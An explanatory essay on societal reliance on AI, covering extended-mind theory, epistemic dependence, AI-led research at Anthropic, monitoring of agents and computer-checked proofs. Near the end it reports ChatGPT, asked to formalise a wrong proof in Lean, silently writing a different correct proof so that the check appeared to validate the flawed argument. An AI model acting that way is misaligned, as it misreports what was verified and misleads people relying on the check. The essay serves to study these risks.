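# Can a civilisation rely on external intelligence and still understand, choose and correct?

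## What does it mean for a civilisation to externalise intelligence?

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead claimed that civilisation advances "by extending the number of important operations" that people can perform without thinking about them. He rejected the conventional advice to make a habit of thinking about what one is doing, calling it "a profoundly erroneous truism", as quoted by MacTutor, the St Andrews archive on the history of mathematics. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

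The remark comes from a chapter on mathematical symbols, which Schneider (2018) excerpts in *QOTD*. Whitehead argues that good notation lets us do by eye, almost mechanically, reasoning that would otherwise take mental effort. Someone who solves 3x + 7 = 22 subtracts 7 from both sides and divides by 3 without asking why these operations keep the equation true. They can still find out why, because schools teach the reasons and textbooks hold the proofs. A pupil who wrongly gets x = 6 can also put 6 back into the equation and see that it fails.

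A civilisation externalises intelligence when it lets something outside human heads, such as a text, an instrument, a program or an AI system, carry out a cognitive task. Every literate society does this, and Whitehead makes a strong case for it. But he also compares thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and must be made only at decisive moments. Somebody has to stay able to think and to recognise when thought is needed. If machines take over that work too, a society might successfully perform a growing number of operations that fewer of its people could explain, decide the purpose of, or correct when they go wrong. How far reliance can go before that happens is disputed, and is partly an empirical question.

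### Four kinds of handover

A society can hand over at least four different things, and mistakes in each come to light in different ways.

Storage is the oldest way to externalise intelligence. A phone stores contacts so that its owner doesn't have to remember the numbers, and if a number is wrong, the owner finds out when a stranger answers. Calculation means reaching an answer by a fixed rule, as a supermarket till does when it adds up a customer's shopping. A customer who doubts the total can add up the receipt by hand, and everyone who applies the rule correctly will get the same sum.

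Judgement means weighing considerations that no fixed rule settles. Someone with two job offers, one better paid and one closer to home, might describe them to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and get a recommendation with reasons. To check the advice, the person has to weigh the offers, which is the work the chatbot saved. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that generative AI breaks with earlier technology because older tools supported single cognitive functions, while generative AI produces explanations, synthesises evidence, evaluates alternatives and recommends actions. Theirs is a position paper, which argues for this distinction but does not measure it.

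Initiative means detecting that something needs doing and starting on it unasked. A thermostat does this within one narrow rule. Dots, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and has a much wider remit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* gives OpenAI's example of an early tester who had not submitted an invoice. Dots detected that it was missing, prepared it, and submitted it once the tester approved. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, Dots does "proactive research" in the user's connected apps when it has no task, though OpenAI limits it to reading in that mode.

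The tester made the final decision about the invoice but did not decide that it needed attention that morning. Failures of initiative are hard to see in such cases. If the agent had missed a second invoice, no wrong answer would have appeared on the screen for anyone to question.

The boundaries between the four are loose. A search engine stores and retrieves information, but its designers have also built a judgement about relevance into the order of the results. People have long handed judgement and initiative to others, as rulers did to ministers and patients did to doctors, but ministers and doctors were people whom somebody else could question or dismiss.

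### Augmentation and substitution

A civilisation can hand over any of these tasks, wholly or in part. *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* (Kaminov, 2026), an essay on society-wide dependence on AI, draws on a distinction between augmentation and substitution from a conceptual paper by Pascal Montagnon. In augmentation the person still performs the mental process, with help, whereas in substitution the machine performs it.

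Kaminov illustrates this with two students who hand in equally impressive essays. One built an argument alone and then used AI to challenge it. The other asked the AI for an argument and edited the wording. A marker who sees only the essays cannot tell who did what. If the marker asks each student what would be left of the essay if its second premise were false, the difference should show fairly quickly, because the first student has already defended the argument and the second has only read and edited it. This is a thought experiment, though, and a careful editor may learn a good deal from a machine's argument.

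Substitution is not bad in itself. Whitehead praised it, and hardly anyone misses being able to recite phone numbers. It becomes a problem when performing the process was also how people acquired or kept an ability they will need later, since that ability can fade or never form. The same student may leave the bibliography to the machine but debate the argument with it, so it makes more sense to classify processes than people. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly object to "unstructured delegation", in which a system takes over the evaluating and nobody changes the human role to match, for instance by demanding justifications or a range of sources. They do not object to deskilling as such, and point out that people have always offloaded memory and calculation onto artefacts.

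### Understanding, choosing and correcting

A society that hands over too much might lose its capacity to understand, to choose and to correct. An invented case helps to distinguish these three capacities. A regional authority uses an AI system to decide when to release water from a reservoir above a town.

Understanding the system's decisions means being able to explain why they hold, say what would change them, and apply the reasoning to a new case. Having the right answer is not enough. Montagnon's proposed test for individuals, reported by Kaminov, is that someone who has finished a task with AI should be able to rebuild the argument, name its assumptions, suggest other answers and use the same logic on a different problem. An engineer at the authority would pass by explaining why the system lowers the reservoir before the autumn rains and working out a sensible rule for another dam with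 a smaller spillway. Working out the rule for the other dam is the harder part, since anyone can repeat an explanation that the system supplied.

Choosing means setting goals and deciding between real alternatives for one's own reasons, with the power to refuse. Someone at the authority has to decide how much income from hydroelectricity to give up for a lower risk of flooding, and no model of rainfall can determine the answer. To test whether the managers are choosing, an evaluator has to examine refusals. The evaluator can give them a recommendation that conflicts with their stated priorities, along with a workable alternative, and observe whether they reject the recommendation and whether their refusal changes the gate settings. The rate of agreement is a poor guide because managers who accept 98 recommendations in 100 may have read and endorsed every one or read none.

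Correcting an error means noticing it, tracing its source, deciding to change course and carrying out the change in time. The natural test here is a simulated drill in which the authority gives the system water-gauge readings that are two metres too low, and times the staff from the first simulated damage until they stop the damage. How short this correction time must be depends on the hazard. If the flood reaches the town nine hours after it first spoils the farmland upstream, and the staff need twelve, they have not corrected the error in time, even if they can explain it afterwards.

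Understanding, choosing and correcting are separate capacities, and a person can have one without the others. The regulator who licenses the reservoir may be unable to follow the hydrology but can still choose what flood risk the region will accept, consult a second team of engineers and withhold the licence. An engineer with no authority over the gates may know exactly why the gauge reads low but be unable to correct the error. A technician may fix a software fault by restoring last week's version without knowing what caused it.

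Governments have licensed power stations and medicines for generations under ministers who could not have worked out the physics or the trial statistics themselves. The ministers' decisions were more than a formality because they could consult independent people who did understand, and because they could say no. Kaminov fears that humans will keep their authority while losing their understanding, and that oversight will then be "ceremonial", but the loss of understanding would not by itself have that effect. The fear is better founded where the independent experts have gone too, or where they all consult the system they are meant to assess.

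### Why a society is more, and less, than its members

A minister's reliance on other people's understanding shows that a society's capacity can be larger than the sum of what its members can do. No single person could build and run a national electricity grid, but countries with the right specialists, manuals and control rooms do. Researchers call this distributed cognition, meaning thinking spread across people and their artefacts. Gutoreva and colleagues add that it works well only when somebody has deliberately designed the coordination.

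A society's capacity can also shrink while every individual stays as able as before. Suppose five reviewers examine a safety report, and each misses a certain error 20% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on the same AI system, which also misses the error 20% of the time, the whole panel misses it one time in five. Testing each reviewer separately would still give the same score as before. Real panels fall somewhere in between, since people trained in the same way share blind spots too.

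Staffing decisions can produce a similar result. In Kaminov's examples, one organisation cuts its analysts because AI does the routine analysis, another stops keeping human-readable documentation because a coding agent can interpret the system directly, and universities redesign their courses around permanent access to AI. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that cuts its analysts can expect to hire new ones if the AI becomes unavailable, and this would work if only one firm did it, but if every firm does the same, there is nobody left to hire.

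Kaminov calls the outcome "civilisational cognitive dependency", in which a society can no longer maintain critical intellectual, technical or administrative functions without continuous access to AI. He proposes the concept but offers no measurements of it. This dependency can develop without anyone becoming less intelligent. So can gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

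### How far reliance had gone by late 2026

Most of the figures on reliance come from the companies that sell the systems. OpenAI says ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). It repeated that figure, and reported more than 100 million paying subscribers, when it opened Dots to more customers later in the year (RTTNews, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). If each user is a separate person, 1.2 billion is roughly one in seven people worldwide.

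The number of users does not show what they hand over. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, told The Free Press Journal's source that early use was mostly for help with writing and coding, and that over the past year users had moved into looking up people, places and products, and into finance and health questions. Some of these newer uses, such as looking up a place, mostly hand over the storage of facts, but a health question can easily be a request for judgement.

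Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures who typed the code, so it does not show who decided what the code should do.

A second figure is more relevant to that question. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, proposes, among other things, tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

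IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, explains the technical meaning of "led" here. Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude leads a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level prompt and humans only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, though more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. Of the four handovers, AL4 covers the calculation and much of the judgement, while a person still supplies the initiative by writing the prompt.

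The method calls for some caution because Claude models assessed Anthropic's own reliance on Claude, and the levels they assigned could be too high or too low. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

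Supervision at Anthropic is also partly automatic. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system checks the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and that across more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software selects about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, for people to review.

On 5 November, METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and found that human researchers remained in control and used the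 models largely as research assistants. Staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR got that number from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it seems hard to reconcile with an overall pace that only roughly doubled.

Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data for the study and then redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make it harder for anyone else to check METR's work (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

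## Is this different from writing, maps and calculators?

People who regard AI as one more tool can point out that the worry about such tools is more than 2,300 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the inventor Theuth offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will do the opposite, because learners who trust marks outside themselves will stop practising their memory. He adds that it gives students "the appearance of wisdom" without its reality.

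The usual reply is that literacy weakened people's memory somewhat but helped them analyse. A listener has trouble comparing the end of a long speech with its beginning, but a reader can put two passages side by side, find a contradiction and show it to somebody else. The philosopher Neil Levy notes in a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that few of us would seriously prefer to return to a society without writing. He thinks critics do better to examine particular technologies than technology as a whole.

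Calculators seem to support the retort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Levy thinks people are probably much worse at mental arithmetic than they used to be. Both could be true, because pupils have a teacher who makes them practise and most adults don't.

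This reply answers Thamus's objection about memory better than his objection about wisdom. People can still mistake owning a text for understanding it, and societies have needed schools, examinations and public argument to limit the harm.

### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers set out a theory of mind that supports the continuity argument. In the video game Tetris, a player can check whether a falling shape will fit by imagining it turned, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 300. Clark and Chalmers argue that pressing the button can be part of the player's thinking, because if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

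In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the role for him that memory plays for her.

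If they are right, Otto still remembers, but with different equipment. Taking the notebook away to test his "real" memory would be like testing Inga's after removing part of her brain. Clark later argued in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) that it is part of our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises.

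*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further, claiming that AI systems working in the background of someone's scheduling and communication could become part of that person's cognition. The system and user would have to adapt to each other, and the system would have to do the same job as the relevant mental function and be causally coupled to the user's thinking. The paper challenges opponents to name something measurable that such a system would still lack, or give up functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. It also accepts that the theory fails if long-term studies don't find the predicted convergence between user and system.

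I find it hard to see, though, how this would reassure anyone about dependence.

Clark and Chalmers note that removing the external part lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would, which makes losing a tool more serious. Extending the mind with a tool also does not guarantee good thinking. Their "Twin Otto" once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes the wrong address and walks to the wrong street. Rivera‑Novoa and Duarte Arias also start from extended cognition in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (2025), and warn that generative AI risks reducing students' cognitive activity.

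### The tradition that counts the losses

A line of French thinkers has drawn a darker conclusion from the same facts. In *Gesture and Speech*, published in French in 1964 and 1965, the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan described human evolution as exteriorisation, in which people move functions of the body into objects. Stone blades took over cutting from the teeth, engines took over the work of muscles, and writing and card indexes took over memory. Automatic machines even took over gesture, the craftsman's practised sequence of hand movements. Leroi-Gourhan saw exteriorisation as the source of human power, but he worried about a species with nothing left for its hands to do, because he believed people think partly with their hands.

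From the 1990s, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler built on this work, concentrating on the loss of know-how. He called this proletarianisation, by which he meant losing knowledge more than losing money. When a weaver's skill is built into a power loom, the person who minds the loom no longer needs to know how to weave, and the next generation of loom minders may not know anyone who does. Theuth's word for writing is *pharmakon*, which in Greek can mean a remedy or a poison. Stiegler thought every technology was both, and he didn't want to abolish looms or writing.

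Whether a tool helps or harms people depends largely on whether they learn the skill it carries. A child can learn to prove things by studying written proofs, but nobody learns to weave by minding a loom. Asking whether people learn the skill is more useful than asking whether a tool takes over a task, since every tool does that. However, Leroi-Gourhan and Stiegler were interpreting history and did not measure the losses they described. A full account should also include the skills that new machines demanded, such as repairing the looms.

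Repair is the central problem in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in small hexagonal rooms, where a worldwide Machine meets all their needs. They have forgotten that humans built it, and treat it as a mystical being. Each technician knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops faults and the bath water starts to stink, people complain, then get used to it. By the time they learn that the apparatus for mending the Machine has broken, it is too late. A story can't show how likely this is, but this one describes a plausible order of events, in which understanding disappears long before anything fails, and people adjust to the early faults that should have warned them.

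### Comparing the tools

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many functions across many subjects. Writing can also cover any subject, but it mainly stores and transmits information, and a calculator mainly calculates. An analyst can use the same model to find figures, pick a statistical method, run it and write up the result. With narrower tools, an analyst who stopped practising one of these steps would usually have kept practising the others.

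Opacity is not entirely new, since most people who use a pocket calculator couldn't explain its circuits. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not, or cannot, follow its relevant steps. A calculator user can still check the answer by redoing the sum, as with the supermarket receipt, but nobody can check advice about a job offer that way. Gutoreva and colleagues add that AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. Someone doing research in a library might notice halfway through that all the books come from one publisher, while the reader of a finished summary may never see the list of sources. Displaying sources reduces this problem for users who open them.

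AI has one advantage over writing for people trying to understand something, because it can respond to their questions. Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that a written text only repeats the same words when a reader questions it. A student can ask a language model for a simpler explanation, an objection or a new example and get one.

But a system that adapts to its user can also change the user. Margondai and colleagues borrow the term "AI extenders" from a 2019 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, and list the risks as atrophy of the extended ability, dependency, and manipulation through the extender. A notebook might cause atrophy and dependency, but it is poorly suited to manipulation because it doesn't adjust its entries to Otto's moods. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* treats mutual adaptation as a sign that a system is becoming part of the mind. Mutual adaptation would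 also make the system better at influencing that mind.

Ownership differs too. Otto owns his notebook, and a printed book stays readable after the publisher goes bankrupt. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and the company can change its behaviour, raise its price or withdraw it. Earlier societies also relied on things other people owned, including newspapers, telephone exchanges and official maps, so the difference is one of degree. It is still large, because an owner who changes the model changes the advice every user gets, possibly overnight. Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and keep, are more like calculators in this respect.

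Margondai and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 39.4% of American adults aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That is nearly double the rate for the personal computer three years after its introduction. The comparison is a little unfair because people had to buy a computer, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. The speed of adoption matters mainly because societies needed time to adapt to earlier tools. They developed libraries, proofreading and rules about forged documents over many centuries of using writing, and nobody knows how much of that kind of adaptation a society can fit into a decade.

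The continuity argument depends most on people having a higher-level task to move up to. A paper map shows the layout of the streets, and the traveller works out the route. Satellite navigation works out the route too, but the driver still picks the destination. Margondai and colleagues cite a study linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory. Like Gutoreva and colleagues, they suggest that generative AI may be a break from earlier tools, in their view because it also takes over composing thoughts. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support.

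They suggest that people's higher-level task should be to specify what they want, verify the result and oversee the system. They see this shift in experiments but barely at all in labour-market data. It suits people who already know the work. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts can check a machine's draft, but a trainee who starts out as a checker has to gain that knowledge elsewhere. AI agents that find tasks unasked, as Dots did with the missing invoice, are also beginning to take over some of the specifying. Still, few people in 1970 could have listed the jobs computers would create, so our difficulty in naming the next task is only weak evidence that there won't be one.

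### Is a hosted model part of its user's mind?

Clark and Chalmers thought only some handy tools belonged to the mind. They picked out four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They thought it debatable whether past endorsement was required. In 1998, they thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" for most users by these standards.

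A hosted model does well on easy access, because anyone with a phone and a signal can consult it in seconds. A short outage need not matter, since Inga can't consult her memory while asleep either. Someone who checks every decision with a chatbot meets the condition of constant use, but someone who asks it for a recipe once a month does not.

Past endorsement is harder for a model to satisfy. Otto's entry was in the notebook before he looked. A model composes its answer on request and may give a different one tomorrow, so the user can't have endorsed the answer beforehand. Notes the user has told the system to save are an exception, and they resemble Otto's notebook quite closely.

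The argument that a tool can become part of its user's mind requires the user to endorse its output automatically. Margondai and colleagues point to studies in which language models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right, and conclude that users should not endorse the output automatically. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended", while a careless user who accepts everything meets the requirement. So the less critically people use a model, the stronger the case for counting it as part of their minds, which suggests that a society that wants to correct its errors shouldn't make this kind of extension its goal.

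Philosophers have since moved towards accounts in which integration comes in degrees. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) observes that the original criteria seem to follow from cases like prostheses, which are fixed and always carried. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Richard Heersmink's list of dimensions of integration, which includes trust, personalisation, information flow and the durability of the coupling. A hosted model could score highly on personalisation and information flow but poorly on durability if its provider keeps replacing it.

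To the objection that someone could take Otto's notebook away, Clark and Chalmers replied that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and that this possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Their reply is weaker for a hosted model, because the provider alters it as routine maintenance, while altering Inga's memory without her consent would be a crime. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. If so, a provider would have greater obligations to its users if its model were part of their minds.

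Otto also decides for himself when to open the notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested whether a language model could itself be an extended system. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions using passages retrieved from 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that it did not qualify, partly because a separate app triggered each retrieval and the model only received the passages. A person whose AI agent decides when to look something up, and how to act on it, is in some ways closer to that model than to Otto.

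The same paper discusses a version of Inga who looks up an address in a notebook although she also remembers it. Smart and colleagues compare her to someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally but uses pen and paper. They argue that the written method still counts as extended thinking even when the person could do without it. On this argument, people could embrace the extended mind and still keep some abilities in reserve.

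### Which abilities should people keep?

Levy proposes a rule for choosing which abilities people should keep. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Lynch, in which people have become even more reliant on networked information systems and the systems suddenly fail. Nobody can predict which skills people would then need, so Levy suggests preserving general-purpose capacities, those that would help in all or most situations. People could outsource everything else freely. He would accept a brain implant that translated Sanskrit, since reading Sanskrit isn't a general-purpose capacity. He might even accept one that did calculus, because he could keep his "maths brain" in shape with other mathematics.

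The calculus example works only while people still do other mathematics. If one system takes over calculus, then algebra, then the household budget, each handover looks harmless because people still do the remaining tasks, but eventually none remain. The rule therefore has to cover everything a person outsources, taken together. Experiments are needed to find out how much practice it takes to keep an ability.

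Levy doesn't list the capacities, but understanding, choosing and correcting suggest some candidates. People would need to be able to follow an argument and find the premise it depends on, work out what they want before hearing a recommendation, and judge whose word to trust. They would also need a rough sense of which answers are plausible. Someone who has forgotten long division but knows that 19% of 400 must be a little under 80 will notice when a machine gives 760.

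These capacities are less general than they sound. Noticing an implausible drug dose takes some knowledge of drugs, which a talent for spotting bad arguments doesn't provide. If a society kept only general-purpose capacities, its people might know how to question claims without being able to tell which ones were suspicious. Some specialists would also have to keep detailed knowledge of their subjects.

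Levy himself doubts that the rule would save anyone if the networks failed. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition starved in a region that the local Netsilik people considered rich in resources. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia died because they didn't know how to prepare nardoo plants for food. However capable the explorers were, they lacked knowledge that many people had accumulated over generations. Levy concludes that building redundancy into our networks may matter more than relying on them less.

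That argument is persuasive about a total collapse, but a network can also keep running and give wrong answers. A backup system then helps only if somebody notices the error and has a reason to consult the backup. General-purpose capacities are more useful in this case than in the wilderness, because the rest of society is still working and the person who notices the error can call on it.

Levy also distinguishes the capacities people need to flourish from those that are important for beings like us to develop whether or not we need them. The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends something like the second idea in her Prospect column. She argues that we are right to value learning apart from its outputs, because working to acquire knowledge teaches people to think for themselves, tolerate frustration and examine their prejudices. If Mudd is right, some abilities would be worth keeping even if the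 machines never failed, and we could not identify them by imagining a breakdown. One could object that people learn these virtues from some subjects and can safely leave the rest to machines.

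## Can a society understand what none of its members understands?

Nobody understands more than a small part of the society they live in. In a 2015 essay for Edge, the musician Brian Eno describes a day at his cottage. It doesn't trouble him that he has no idea how the oil reached his central heating, how his radio works or why he shouldn't plant his daffodil bulbs later than December. He compares civilisation to a vast computer that takes in people's problems and returns solutions they don't really understand, and he regards digital AI as its latest detail.

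But somebody could explain almost everything on Eno's list. A heating engineer understands the burner and a plant breeder understands the bulbs, and if Eno doubted either of them, he could ask another question. Relying on a machine whose workings nobody can explain might be a different kind of dependence, or only more of the same kind.

### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends people in Eno's position. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and he points out that nobody lives long enough to gather the evidence for everything they believe. He argues that if A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to think A does, B can rationally believe the claim even if B could not repeat A's inquiry, judge its quality or follow its reasoning. People who insisted on checking everything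 themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how often a beam of light produced charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

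Hardwig leaves the reader to decide who, if anyone, knew the result. Perhaps a person can know something without having the evidence for it or even fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the community knows it, and its members can say "we know" but not "I know". If so, a society can understand things that none of its members understands, because each member understands a part and they can question one another about how the parts fit. The physicists did this when the people closest to the data drafted the paper and the whole team then met to argue about the methods.

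Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. If B trusts C, who trusts A, and A is only repeating a rumour, adding more people to the chain will not make the claim better supported. Other philosophers object that an expert's word is itself evidence for what the expert says, but its value still depends on the expert having reasons.

### When the last link is a machine

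Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless, relying on an AI system that classified a photograph of it. The patient trusts the doctor and the doctor trusts the system, which learned from thousands of labelled photographs and follows no rule that anyone can state. The people who tested the system may know that it was right about 97 moles in 100. Trust in the diagnosis ultimately rests on this track record, which is good evidence that the system is reliable, but nobody involved can say what makes this particular mole harmless.

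A track record can be enough for rational belief. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. They knew that aspirin worked without understanding why. Prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, so Vane's finding explained why aspirin irritates the stomach, which had seemed a separate effect.

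Understanding helps people to anticipate cases they haven't tried, whereas a track record covers only cases like those already in it. If the developers tested the mole system mostly on pale skin, a patient with dark skin can learn little from the 97% figure. Compiling a track record also requires people who can find the right answer another way, such as by biopsy.

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004) and later work on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact account of epistemic opacity. A process may be opaque to people only until they learn how it works. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature prevents them from ever knowing all the elements that matter to its result. A climate simulation that performs trillions of calculations is essentially opaque to everybody, although the scientists who built it understand its equations and can often explain the broad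 pattern of its results. The developers of a large language model start with less understanding, because they choose the data and the training method but don't write the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers.

Programs that people write line by line can become incomprehensible too. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to them. He described large systems that teams of programmers patch for years, until the original programmers have left and nobody can say what rules the system follows. He was particularly worried that owners can then only add to such a system, because any substantial change might break it beyond repair, and that they rely on it more as it grows. In his account, people who lose their understanding of a system also lose much of their ability to correct it.

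The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had taken a more hopeful view in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He observed that people think and walk without knowing how their brains do it, so everyone already uses a black box, a device whose workings the user doesn't know. He expected science to outgrow the supply of scientists, so he imagined machines that would "farm" information. They would grow useful theories somewhat as evolution grows organisms, and people would keep the ones that worked.

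Lem's comparison with the brain is fair but limited, because a new machine has no record comparable to the brain's. Evolution tested human brains over a very long time, in situations much like those in which people use them, and everyone has a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong. People can build up a similar record for a machine when its failures are quick and visible, as with a faulty recipe, but doing so is much harder when the machine plans a country's pensions.

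### A proof too long to read

Mathematics ought to be the field where it is easiest to have better grounds for trust than a track record, because a proof sets out all the reasons. The four colour theorem was an early test of this. In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

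In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that used about 1,200 hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer checked each arrangement and found that none could occur in the map, because replacing it with something simpler would always give a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

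Mathematicians could follow the plan of the four colour proof but could not check all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had brought something like experiment into mathematics, because people believed the result on the strength of a computer run. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. Later work supports his view. A second team cut the list of cases to 633 arrangements in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a fully computer-checked version in 2005, but neither produced a short explanation of why four colours suffice.

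Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves and knew exactly what they were asking the computer to do. OpenAI left much more of the work to its model. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced a large set of results from an unreleased model and said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on fewer than one in ten.

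An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that almost every result came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. The model may also have chosen some of the questions. Several mathematicians found some questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

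### What a computer check guarantees

OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean as well as in English. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, in which every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. If Lean accepts a proof with no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms, the theorem as stated in Lean is true, unless Lean itself has a fault. The part that does the final checking is small enough for specialists to study, and others can write a second checker to test it. Checking a proof this way takes far less work than finding it, which is not true of most work people hand to machines.

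For a checked theorem, Hardwig's chain of trust ends unusually, in a complete set of reasons that anyone may inspect but perhaps nobody has understood. People know on excellent grounds that the theorem is true, but may have no idea why it is true.

A Lean check also doesn't show that the English version of a proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the wrong factors give −1, but the expression equals 1.) ChatGPT instead wrote a proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the English argument it was meant to verify is wrong.

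The same thing can happen because an AI system typically revises its translation until Lean accepts the result, and this procedure doesn't require it to keep the original reasoning. If the original is wrong, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

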